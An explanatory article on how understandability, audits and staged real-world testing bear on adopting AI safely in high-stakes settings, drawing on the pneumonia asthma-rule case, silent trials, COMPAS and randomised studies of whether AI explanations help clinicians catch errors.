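# How understanding, auditing and realistic testing affect the safe adoption of AI in high-stakes settings

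## What it means to understand, audit and test an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems estimate how likely a patient is to die, select welfare applications for investigation, look for tumours in X-rays and help soldiers identify targets. These settings are high-stakes because a mistake can deprive someone of their life, liberty or livelihood. Every such system is sometimes wrong, so an organisation has to decide whether to rely on one without knowing beforehand which cases it will get wrong.

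Hospitals have faced that decision over a pneumonia risk model, a sepsis warning system, an AI system that reads mammograms, and the explanations and training meant to help doctors catch AI errors. Kenyan clinics have faced it over a language model that advises clinicians, and Amsterdam over a welfare model. Armed forces have faced it over military systems, and AI developers over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Such organisations rely on three safeguards: people who understand the system, outsiders who can audit it, and tests under realistic conditions before full use.

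### Who has to understand what

Understandability is how well a given person can predict and explain what a system does. The same system can be clear to the engineer who built it and baffling to the nurse who uses it, or the reverse. A developer needs to know which inputs the model uses, how it combines them, and what data it was trained on. A trained user, such as a doctor or a caseworker, needs to know when the system fails. An overseer, such as a hospital board or a regulator, needs to know what the system was designed to do and which uses, if any, have been approved.

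A user can understand the mathematics of an AI system and still not know something important about how to use it. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) points out that the score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know this, although one sentence of training would be enough to tell them.

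Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market because the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to an older device, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). That route does not require a forward-looking test of whether patients do better. A hospital board that takes "cleared" to mean "shown to help patients" has misunderstood the approval, even if its doctors understand the device well.

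Understanding an AI system also matters to courts and complaints procedures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many laws and institutions assume someone can give reasons for a decision, whether to a rejected job candidate, a bank customer with a low credit limit or a court-martial.

### Readable and opaque models

A readable model is one whose full calculation a person can inspect, such as a short list of if-then rules or a sum of one curve per input. Researchers also call such models interpretable or glass-box. An opaque model is one whose calculation is too complex to follow by inspection, such as a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic. A model can also be hard to inspect because a company keeps it secret, and Rudin uses "black box" for both secret and overly complicated models. Disclosing a secret model does little to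 help people understand it if it is also too complex to follow.

People often interpret an opaque model using a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the model's output to account for it. The explanation may be a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, or a saliency map, which is a heat map marking the parts of an image that mattered most. Rudin argues against trusting these explanations. If one matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the original, so it must fail to match somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

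Even an imitation that matched a model's every output would not necessarily show how the model works, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. Age and criminal history correlate with race in US data, so an imitation of a recidivism model could predict its scores well from race even if the original never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook correlation for dependence in this way when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Heat maps have a different weakness, which is that they show where the relevant pixels are in an image but not what the model does with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

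She recommends using readable models wherever the stakes are high, and says this usually doesn't reduce accuracy for tables of meaningful data. A three-rule list using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, and interpreting the results and fixing the data brought larger gains. She grants that deep networks brought major gains for images, though she thinks developers can build some readability into them. Her case is therefore strong for records about patients, defendants or benefit claimants, but less settled for scans.

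### Audits, and what an auditor may see

An audit is a systematic check of a system against stated claims or standards, by its owner or by an outsider. Some definitions are narrower, out of concern about conflicts of interest. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, require independence, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation". Internal audits can start early and examine every part of a system, but their results are rarely shared outside the organization. The public gives more credence to external audits, but if they begin only after launch, the harm may already have spread. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit only produces information, which somebody else has to act on.

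Auditability is the set of records, access and design features that make a reliable audit possible. It differs from readability, because an opaque model with complete logs, versioned data and a named person responsible for each change can be easier to audit than a simple formula with no recorded history. Verma and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems, through provisions on technical documentation, logs and risk management.

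What an audit can find depends heavily on what the auditor may see:

- **Outputs only.** The auditor chooses inputs and observes what comes back. This can expose errors and unequal treatment, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to try.
- **Test data.** With the cases that the developer used to measure performance, an auditor can check whether some had already appeared in training, which inflates the score, and which kinds of people are missing.
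- **Documents and logs.** Design choices, source code, internal test results and records of use let an auditor trace a fault to its origin and aim new tests at weak spots. On their own they do not let anyone run the system.
- **The model's internals.** An auditor who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) can search for failures far more efficiently, study the mechanism behind an output, and retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities lie dormant in it.

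Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have to an AI system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends outputs-only access as the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and exposes few trade secrets, whereas very broad access could help competitors or attackers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that auditors need more than outputs. No auditor can cover the vast number of possible inputs, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. To address the security risks of broader access, they propose secure research rooms, legal duties, and software that lets auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

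The two positions are closer than they look, because both treat access to outputs as the minimum an audit needs. The sensible level of access depends on the question. With COMPAS, for example, outputs can show that a score falls more heavily on one group than another, but not which inputs produced the difference. Casper and colleagues are surely right that an audit report is hard to interpret if it does not state what access the auditor had.

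### From past data to monitoring in use

Tests of an AI system progress from artificial to realistic conditions, and each stage can expose faults that the previous one could not. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 medical review, lists six stages for its field that apply to other uses with little change.

The easiest test to run uses past data. Developers hold back part of their records, train the model on the rest and measure its performance on the held-back part. This shows whether the model learned a pattern or memorised cases. However, both parts come from the same place and period, so quirks of that place go unnoticed. External validation measures the finished model's performance on data from other places or times. A model that relies on quirks of one hospital's scanner or one city's way of filling in forms may fail here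 for the first time.

Both of those tests use records already collected and cleaned. In a silent test, or shadow mode, the system runs on live cases, but its output affects no one. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this shows whether inputs arrive reliably, how much data is missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system unworkable.

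*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Toronto model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. On past data held back from training, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients without showing the doctors its predictions. On those 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

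The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had obstructions on the right side. Adding age and side to the model brought the AUROC to only 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, but many of the new ones had never been saved as JPEGs. Once the team converted the new images, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model reached about 0.91 on another 711 kidneys, although it still flagged nearly half of those that needed no surgery. Testing on more past images in the old format would not have exposed the fault, and because the test was silent, the fault could not affect anyone's care.

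Silent tests vary a lot in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines for how to run them. Nearly all reported accuracy statistics, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true.

A silent test also leaves out the people who will use the output. A pilot includes them through limited, closely monitored live use, in which the output does affect people. This is the first stage at which evaluators can see whether staff ignore the alerts or show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. A pilot usually lacks a fair comparison, so if patients do better during it, the cause may be the system, a mild winter or the extra attention.

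A randomised trial deals with that by randomly assigning people, or groups of people, to work or be treated with or without the system. On average, the groups then differ only in whether the system is used, so a difference in results reflects its effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that an accurate model may still not help patients if its warnings come too late, repeat what the clinician already knows or prompt needless treatment. A trial with the right outcome measure captures the combined effect of these problems, though it may not show which of them caused a poor result.

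Even a good trial shows only how a system performed while the trial ran. Patients, equipment and working habits change, and users may grow careless as they get used to a system. Monitoring in use is meant to catch such changes, but it is the least developed step. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies on evaluating medical AI after development, not all of them from live use. It also found that monitoring was more useful where it was tied to someone who could correct the fault, a role that is easy to leave out of a budget.

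### Adoption and safe adoption

An organisation adopts an AI system by using it. Adoption is safe if decisions are at least as good as they would be without the system and somebody would notice if that stopped being true. A system can be in use without evidence that it meets this standard. Of the 1,357 AI medical devices that US regulators had authorised by 5 December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link 34 to registered trials and 3 to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Their search relied on trial numbers in the regulator's summaries, so it will have missed some trials. A device without a trial may still be good, but a hospital cannot tell whether it is from the fact that other hospitals have bought it.

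An accurate AI system can leave an organisation worse off even when a human checks every answer, as this invented example shows. The system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Two reviewers, Ada and Ben, each see all its answers and can reject any of them and decide the case from scratch. When they do, they are right 80% of the time.

| | Accept everything | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | 0 | 5 | 2 |
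| Right answers rejected (of 90) | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Right answers kept | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Rejected cases then decided correctly (80%) | 0 | 11.2 | 16 |
| **Correct in the end** | **90** | **92.2** | **88** |

Ada improves on the system, but Ben does worse than a reviewer who accepts every answer, even though he intervenes more often than Ada and is just as good at deciding cases. Rejecting a wrong answer adds 0.8 correct decisions on average, and rejecting a right one loses 0.2. Rejecting therefore helps only if more than one in five of the rejected answers are wrong. The share is 5 in 14 for Ada and 2 in 20 for Ben. Ben's share is the same as the share of wrong answers among all the cases, so he picks out wrong answers no better than if he chose at random.

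The example favours reviewers because they can reject a right answer and still arrive back at it. In a yes-or-no decision, such as granting or refusing a loan, overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) analyses this stricter case, in which a reviewer has to reject more wrong answers than right ones to improve the results. With the same rejections, Ada would end on 86.

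Calibrated reliance, which Ada has and Ben lacks, means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers often call it appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes two failures, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). How often people follow the system is a poor guide to either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow it two-thirds of the time. The users are right in every case if they overrule only its wrong answers, but in just a third of cases if they overrule only its right ones.

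Understanding an AI system helps only to the extent that it lets people tell right answers from wrong ones, and an explanation can make people more likely to follow advice without helping them do that. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concluded that explanations rarely produce calibrated reliance and sometimes damage it. In a later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow the advice more, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode about 40% of the wrong advice without explanations and about 38% with them.

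## A pneumonia risk model whose error doctors could read

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home. Home treatment is cheaper, and more comfortable for patients with mild cases. One of the models was a set of if-then rules, including the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

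As medical advice, this rule is dangerously wrong, because asthmatics who catch pneumonia and stay out of hospital are at much higher risk than other people. But it was true of the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who followed the rule and sent asthmatics home would have denied them the treatment that made their risk look low. Caruana had worked on the original project, but this account dates from two decades later and gives no figures for the care that asthmatics received.

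### Why tests on past data missed the error

The project's models did well on past data. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died.

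The rule-based system looked good too. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) report a version that labelled 1,521 of the test patients low-risk. Only 15 of them had died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%.

These results could not expose the asthma error, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatics at home, 5% of asthmatics in intensive care and 11% of other hospital patients. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, the records contain only the 5% death rate for asthmatics. A model that treats asthma as protective will then predict deaths in the test data better than one that treats it as a danger. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their database covered only hospital patients,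 and that using the model to send people home therefore assumed low-risk patients would do no worse there. They planned to check this assumption on data that included outpatients.

External validation would probably have missed the error as well, if hospitals elsewhere also gave asthmatics intensive care. A silent test would probably have missed it too, because doctors who couldn't see the model's output would have kept treating asthmatics as before. A pilot might have revealed the error, but only through the deaths of patients whom doctors had sent home. Randomly withholding intensive care from asthmatics would show their true risk, but it would be unethical.

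The researchers caught the error because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to doubt it. They reasoned that their neural network must have learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have fixed that pattern, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they had no good way to find out what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received prompt care, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home too.

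The team judged the network too risky for patients and chose logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight. They did so even though the network performed better on one of the project's datasets, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight.

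### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the same 14,199 records with a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It works out a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the chance of dying, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, or risk score. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that turns one input, such as age, into a number of points, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a selected pair of inputs. One extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs.

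Suppose a patient is 86 years old, has a fever above 41.5°C and scores zero on every other term. With approximate values from the paper, the sum is:

| | Points | Running score | Chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |

The training program builds each curve out of many small decision trees, each of which slightly reduces the errors left by the earlier ones. It repeats this on 100 random samples of the training data and averages the results. Where the 100 versions differ, the graph has wide error bars. After fitting these curves, the program looks for pairs of inputs that account for the remaining errors. For this model, it ranked all 1,035 possible pairs and kept ten.

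A factor adds to the predicted risk where its curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below. The age curve is low and flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs steeply until about 90. A pair of factors is shown as a heat map, and the map for age and cancer shows the highest risk among the youngest cancer patients. Some graphs also reveal oddities in the data, such as a heart-rate curve that was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found no recorded rates in that range, apparently because the database stored every normal rate as zero.

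The new model also learned the asthma pattern. An expert can repair it by setting the asthma curve to zero, which removes its effect, or by redrawing the curve so that asthma adds risk. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so an expert can delete one without raising or lowering everyone's predictions. However, the expert can't learn from the records how much risk asthma really adds, because the records don't show what happens to asthmatics without hospital care.

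The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk of death, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation. They are less sure about two small jumps in the age curve. The jump at 67 could reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and the one at 86 could reflect how doctors treat very old patients, but either could be noise. Answering the questions these patterns raise takes more than reading the model. Doctors reading it could also easily miss a harmful pattern that fits what they already believe, because it would not seem odd to them.

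### Accuracy against opaque models

The paper compares the additive models with logistic regression and two opaque methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
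| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and nearly tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The margins are small, and the table doesn't include a neural network. All these models could gain accuracy from the asthma pattern, so correcting a model would probably lower its test score slightly but make it safer to use in patient care.

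The readmission model used 3,956 inputs and had more than 4,000 terms, too many for experts to examine carefully. Caruana and colleagues instead listed the terms that added most to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms all counted hospital stays. Such a list describes the calculation accurately, but an error like the asthma one would appear at the bottom because it lowers a patient's score.

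*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes this model's successor, the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft released in a free software package. The new model is a faster implementation of the same algorithm. The program trains on one input at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The finished curve for each input serves as a lookup table, so a prediction takes only a few lookups and additions. The new model matched or beat XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on four of five datasets and lost narrowly on the fifth. But its developers ran the comparison themselves and left every model on its default settings, and one of the datasets had only 303 records.

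*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still describes the explainable boosting machine as a leading readable model. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) applies it to eye-scan data to detect multiple sclerosis early, though in research rather than in clinics. Amsterdam chose this type of model for its welfare applications.

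### Should high-stakes decisions require readable models?

In a talk on the pneumonia case, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUROC of 0.95. He argued that it would still be unsafe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it.

Rudin takes a similar view and proposes a policy that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. She thinks the market won't produce readable models by itself, because a company that charges for each prediction loses its business if customers can do the calculation themselves. The company also doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes, whereas a prisoner with a wrongly calculated score may spend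 extra years in jail.

She accepts that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but argues that the extra effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. She thinks a well-built readable model might find the same hidden patterns that people credit opaque models with finding. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model.

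The pneumonia case supports her view for patient records, since making the model readable reduced its accuracy little or not at all. It also suggests a compromise in which developers train a readable model on the same data, use it to look for suspicious patterns, and then deploy a more accurate opaque model. The Pittsburgh team could have done this but decided against it, because the rules could reveal only some of what the network had learned.

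Rudin's position is harder to apply to images and language. An additive model needs inputs that mean something individually, and a single pixel doesn't. The pneumonia models did use chest X-rays, but only as seven findings, such as a collapsed lung, already in the hospital records. A system meant to find the abnormality can't start from such a list. Rudin points out that opacity is risky here too, and cites a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's illness. But her rule applies only where a readable model performs equally well, so it gives little guidance to a hospital choosing between opaque systems for reading scans.

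Correlated inputs make the curves harder to interpret, even in tables of records. If two inputs carry much the same information, training can split an effect between them, and a flaw that would look alarming on one curve may look harmless when spread across two. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated input and retraining the model changes the curves.

Setting the asthma curve to zero may not remove all of asthma's influence on the score, because the pneumonia data also include a count of each patient's diseases, and asthma is one of the ten diseases that Cooper and colleagues list. The terms for pairs of inputs can also mislead. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran R and Das Mahapatra, 2023) reports that explainable boosting machines can show false interactions between redundant inputs, or let one input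 dominate all the interactions.

### Do readable models help people spot errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 members of the public. In the first, participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments. One group worked alone. The other four had help from a simple model with either two or eight inputs, and either could or could not see its arithmetic. The model's predictions were nearly the same in all four groups, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

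After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were odd, with one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced both apartments by a lot.

People who saw the arithmetic of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they did understand it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-input model, even though simply copying the model would have given them better answers. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the arithmetic stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The later experiments varied the set-up:

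| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of showing the arithmetic on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original set-up | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

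Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and the fourth experiment fits that explanation. The results may not apply to experts, or to models shown as curves instead of a list of weights. The eight-input model also subtracted value for each additional room, to allow for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have mistaken this for an error. Trials with doctors have instead tested post-hoc explanations of opaque models.

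The experiments are consistent with the asthma case, because the Pittsburgh researchers examined the rules before any patient depended on them, whereas the participants had to notice a fault while judging one apartment after another. The experimenters also benefited from a readable model. They saw the large weight on bathrooms, realised where the model would fail and used this to design the odd apartments. For people using a model case by case, the experimenters suggest automatic warnings about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the arithmetic until users ask for it.

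## Whether explanations and training help doctors catch an AI system's errors

Doctors can't check an opaque model's calculation for faults the way the Pittsburgh team did when it read the asthma rule. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has therefore asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The hope is that doctors will reject advice when they see a bad reason for it. Courses on how AI systems go wrong are also meant to help doctors reject bad advice.

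### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial of AI explanations in *JAMA*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. Each clinician read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinician judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so each vignette produced three answers that could be right or wrong.

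The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that clinicians first judged two patients without help, with a baseline accuracy of 73%, then six with an AI prediction and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used deliberately biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary from a US health agency.

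The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Jabbour and her colleagues had trained it to predict age from X-rays, then presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The age model's heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. The researchers considered this an obvious warning and expected clinicians to notice it.

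| Change from baseline accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models hurt clinicians' diagnoses far more than the standard model helped them, and the heat maps barely reduced the harm. Most of the harm was a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians who saw the biased predictions more often diagnosed illnesses that patients did not have.

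If the small differences between the two groups are real, the heat maps helped somewhat. Suppose a hospital's system behaves like the standard model for some patients and like the biased one for others. On these figures, the system would do more harm than good once about one patient in five received a biased prediction, or about one in three if doctors were also shown heat maps. But the researchers described the heat maps as having "seemingly no effect" on reliance on the biased models, so the threshold may be no higher with heat maps than without them.

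Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the bones will notice the fault only if they know that the colours mark what the model used, and ask why a pneumonia model would use bone. Rudin pointed out this weakness of heat maps.

The trial has limits. It was a web survey, the clinicians were younger than average, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Each clinician also saw only six predictions, which gave them little time to learn how the model behaved. On the other hand, half the AI vignettes used a biased model, and the explanations made the bias unusually obvious. In a hospital, a fault might affect a few patients in a hundred and be much harder to see on the heat map.

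### Written reasoning from a language model

A language model can explain its advice in words, and a doctor can check the explanation against their own medical knowledge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three ways of presenting a model's advice to 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

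One group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and the researchers left its mistakes in. The advice came in three formats. The first gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third gave step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

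| Format | Radiologists | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

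Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, and the higher figure is for cases in which both were wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, a wrong diagnosis always came with a wrong explanation, because the model writes reasoning that leads up to its answer.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

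Radiologists in the step-by-step group scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists in the step-by-step group also followed correct advice a little more often, in 91–94% of cases compared with 81–90%.

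The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did best. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists were right in 94% of those cases with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second check leaves out the cases where the advice differed most, so it could miss a real benefit. Still, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning could come partly from better advice rather than from the format.

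The study acknowledges that the steps a language model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. A doctor can use them to check whether the diagnosis fits the patient, but sound written reasoning doesn't prove that the model works soundly.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Two studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, used a system designed to explain itself as a dermatologist would. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles with the visual signs they relied on, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. The researchers then trained the system to detect these signs. It named the signs it found and outlined them on the image.

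In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose images of melanomas and harmless moles, first without help, then with an AI system's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and explanations. The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they identified correctly, rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the diagnoses. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

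The explanations had a clearer effect on clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which rose by about 12%, and on their trust in the system, which rose by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often when they saw explanations. When the system was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase could also be chance, but it is not evidence that the explanations helped them catch errors.

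The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, half of them melanomas. Their average balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the system's diagnoses and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. On 16 images, the average gain of 2.8 points is a little under half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

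The study tracked where people looked, using either a webcam or a dedicated eye-tracking device. The gain was statistically significant among the 51 people in the webcam group but not among the 25 who used the device, though a gain of this size would have been hard to detect in such a small group.

The researchers offer three reasons why the second study succeeded and the first did not. Participants only had to make a diagnosis, while those in the first study also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The new system was more accurate (86.5% versus 81%). It also showed only the explanation it was most confident in, while the earlier version showed all of them, including doubtful ones. The last reason fits the apartment-pricing experiments, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that extra numbers distracted people from an obvious oddity.

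Practice may also explain some of the gain, because all the doctors saw the explanations in the second round, on images they had already diagnosed once. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Varying the order of the rounds would have settled whether practice contributed.

Part of the improvement could also come from dermatologists agreeing with the system more often. They agreed with it on 85.5% of images without explanations and 87.4% with them. The system was more accurate on its test images than the dermatologists were in the study, so following it more often would tend to raise their scores even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

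### Better accuracy without more caught errors

The gains look smaller when AI with explanations is compared with the same AI system without them, rather than with no AI. A table in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research up to November 2025, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans.

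| Study | Explanation | Gain over AI without explanation, in points | What else could account for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour, standard model | Heat map | 1.5 | Different clinicians in each group |
| Neurosurgeons | Heat map | 0.8 (not significant) | Explanation always shown last |
| Melanoma, first study | Named signs, all shown | 0.9 (not significant) | Explanation always shown last |
| Melanoma, second study | Named signs, only the most certain shown | 2.8 | Explanation always shown last |
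| Radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 | More accurate advice |

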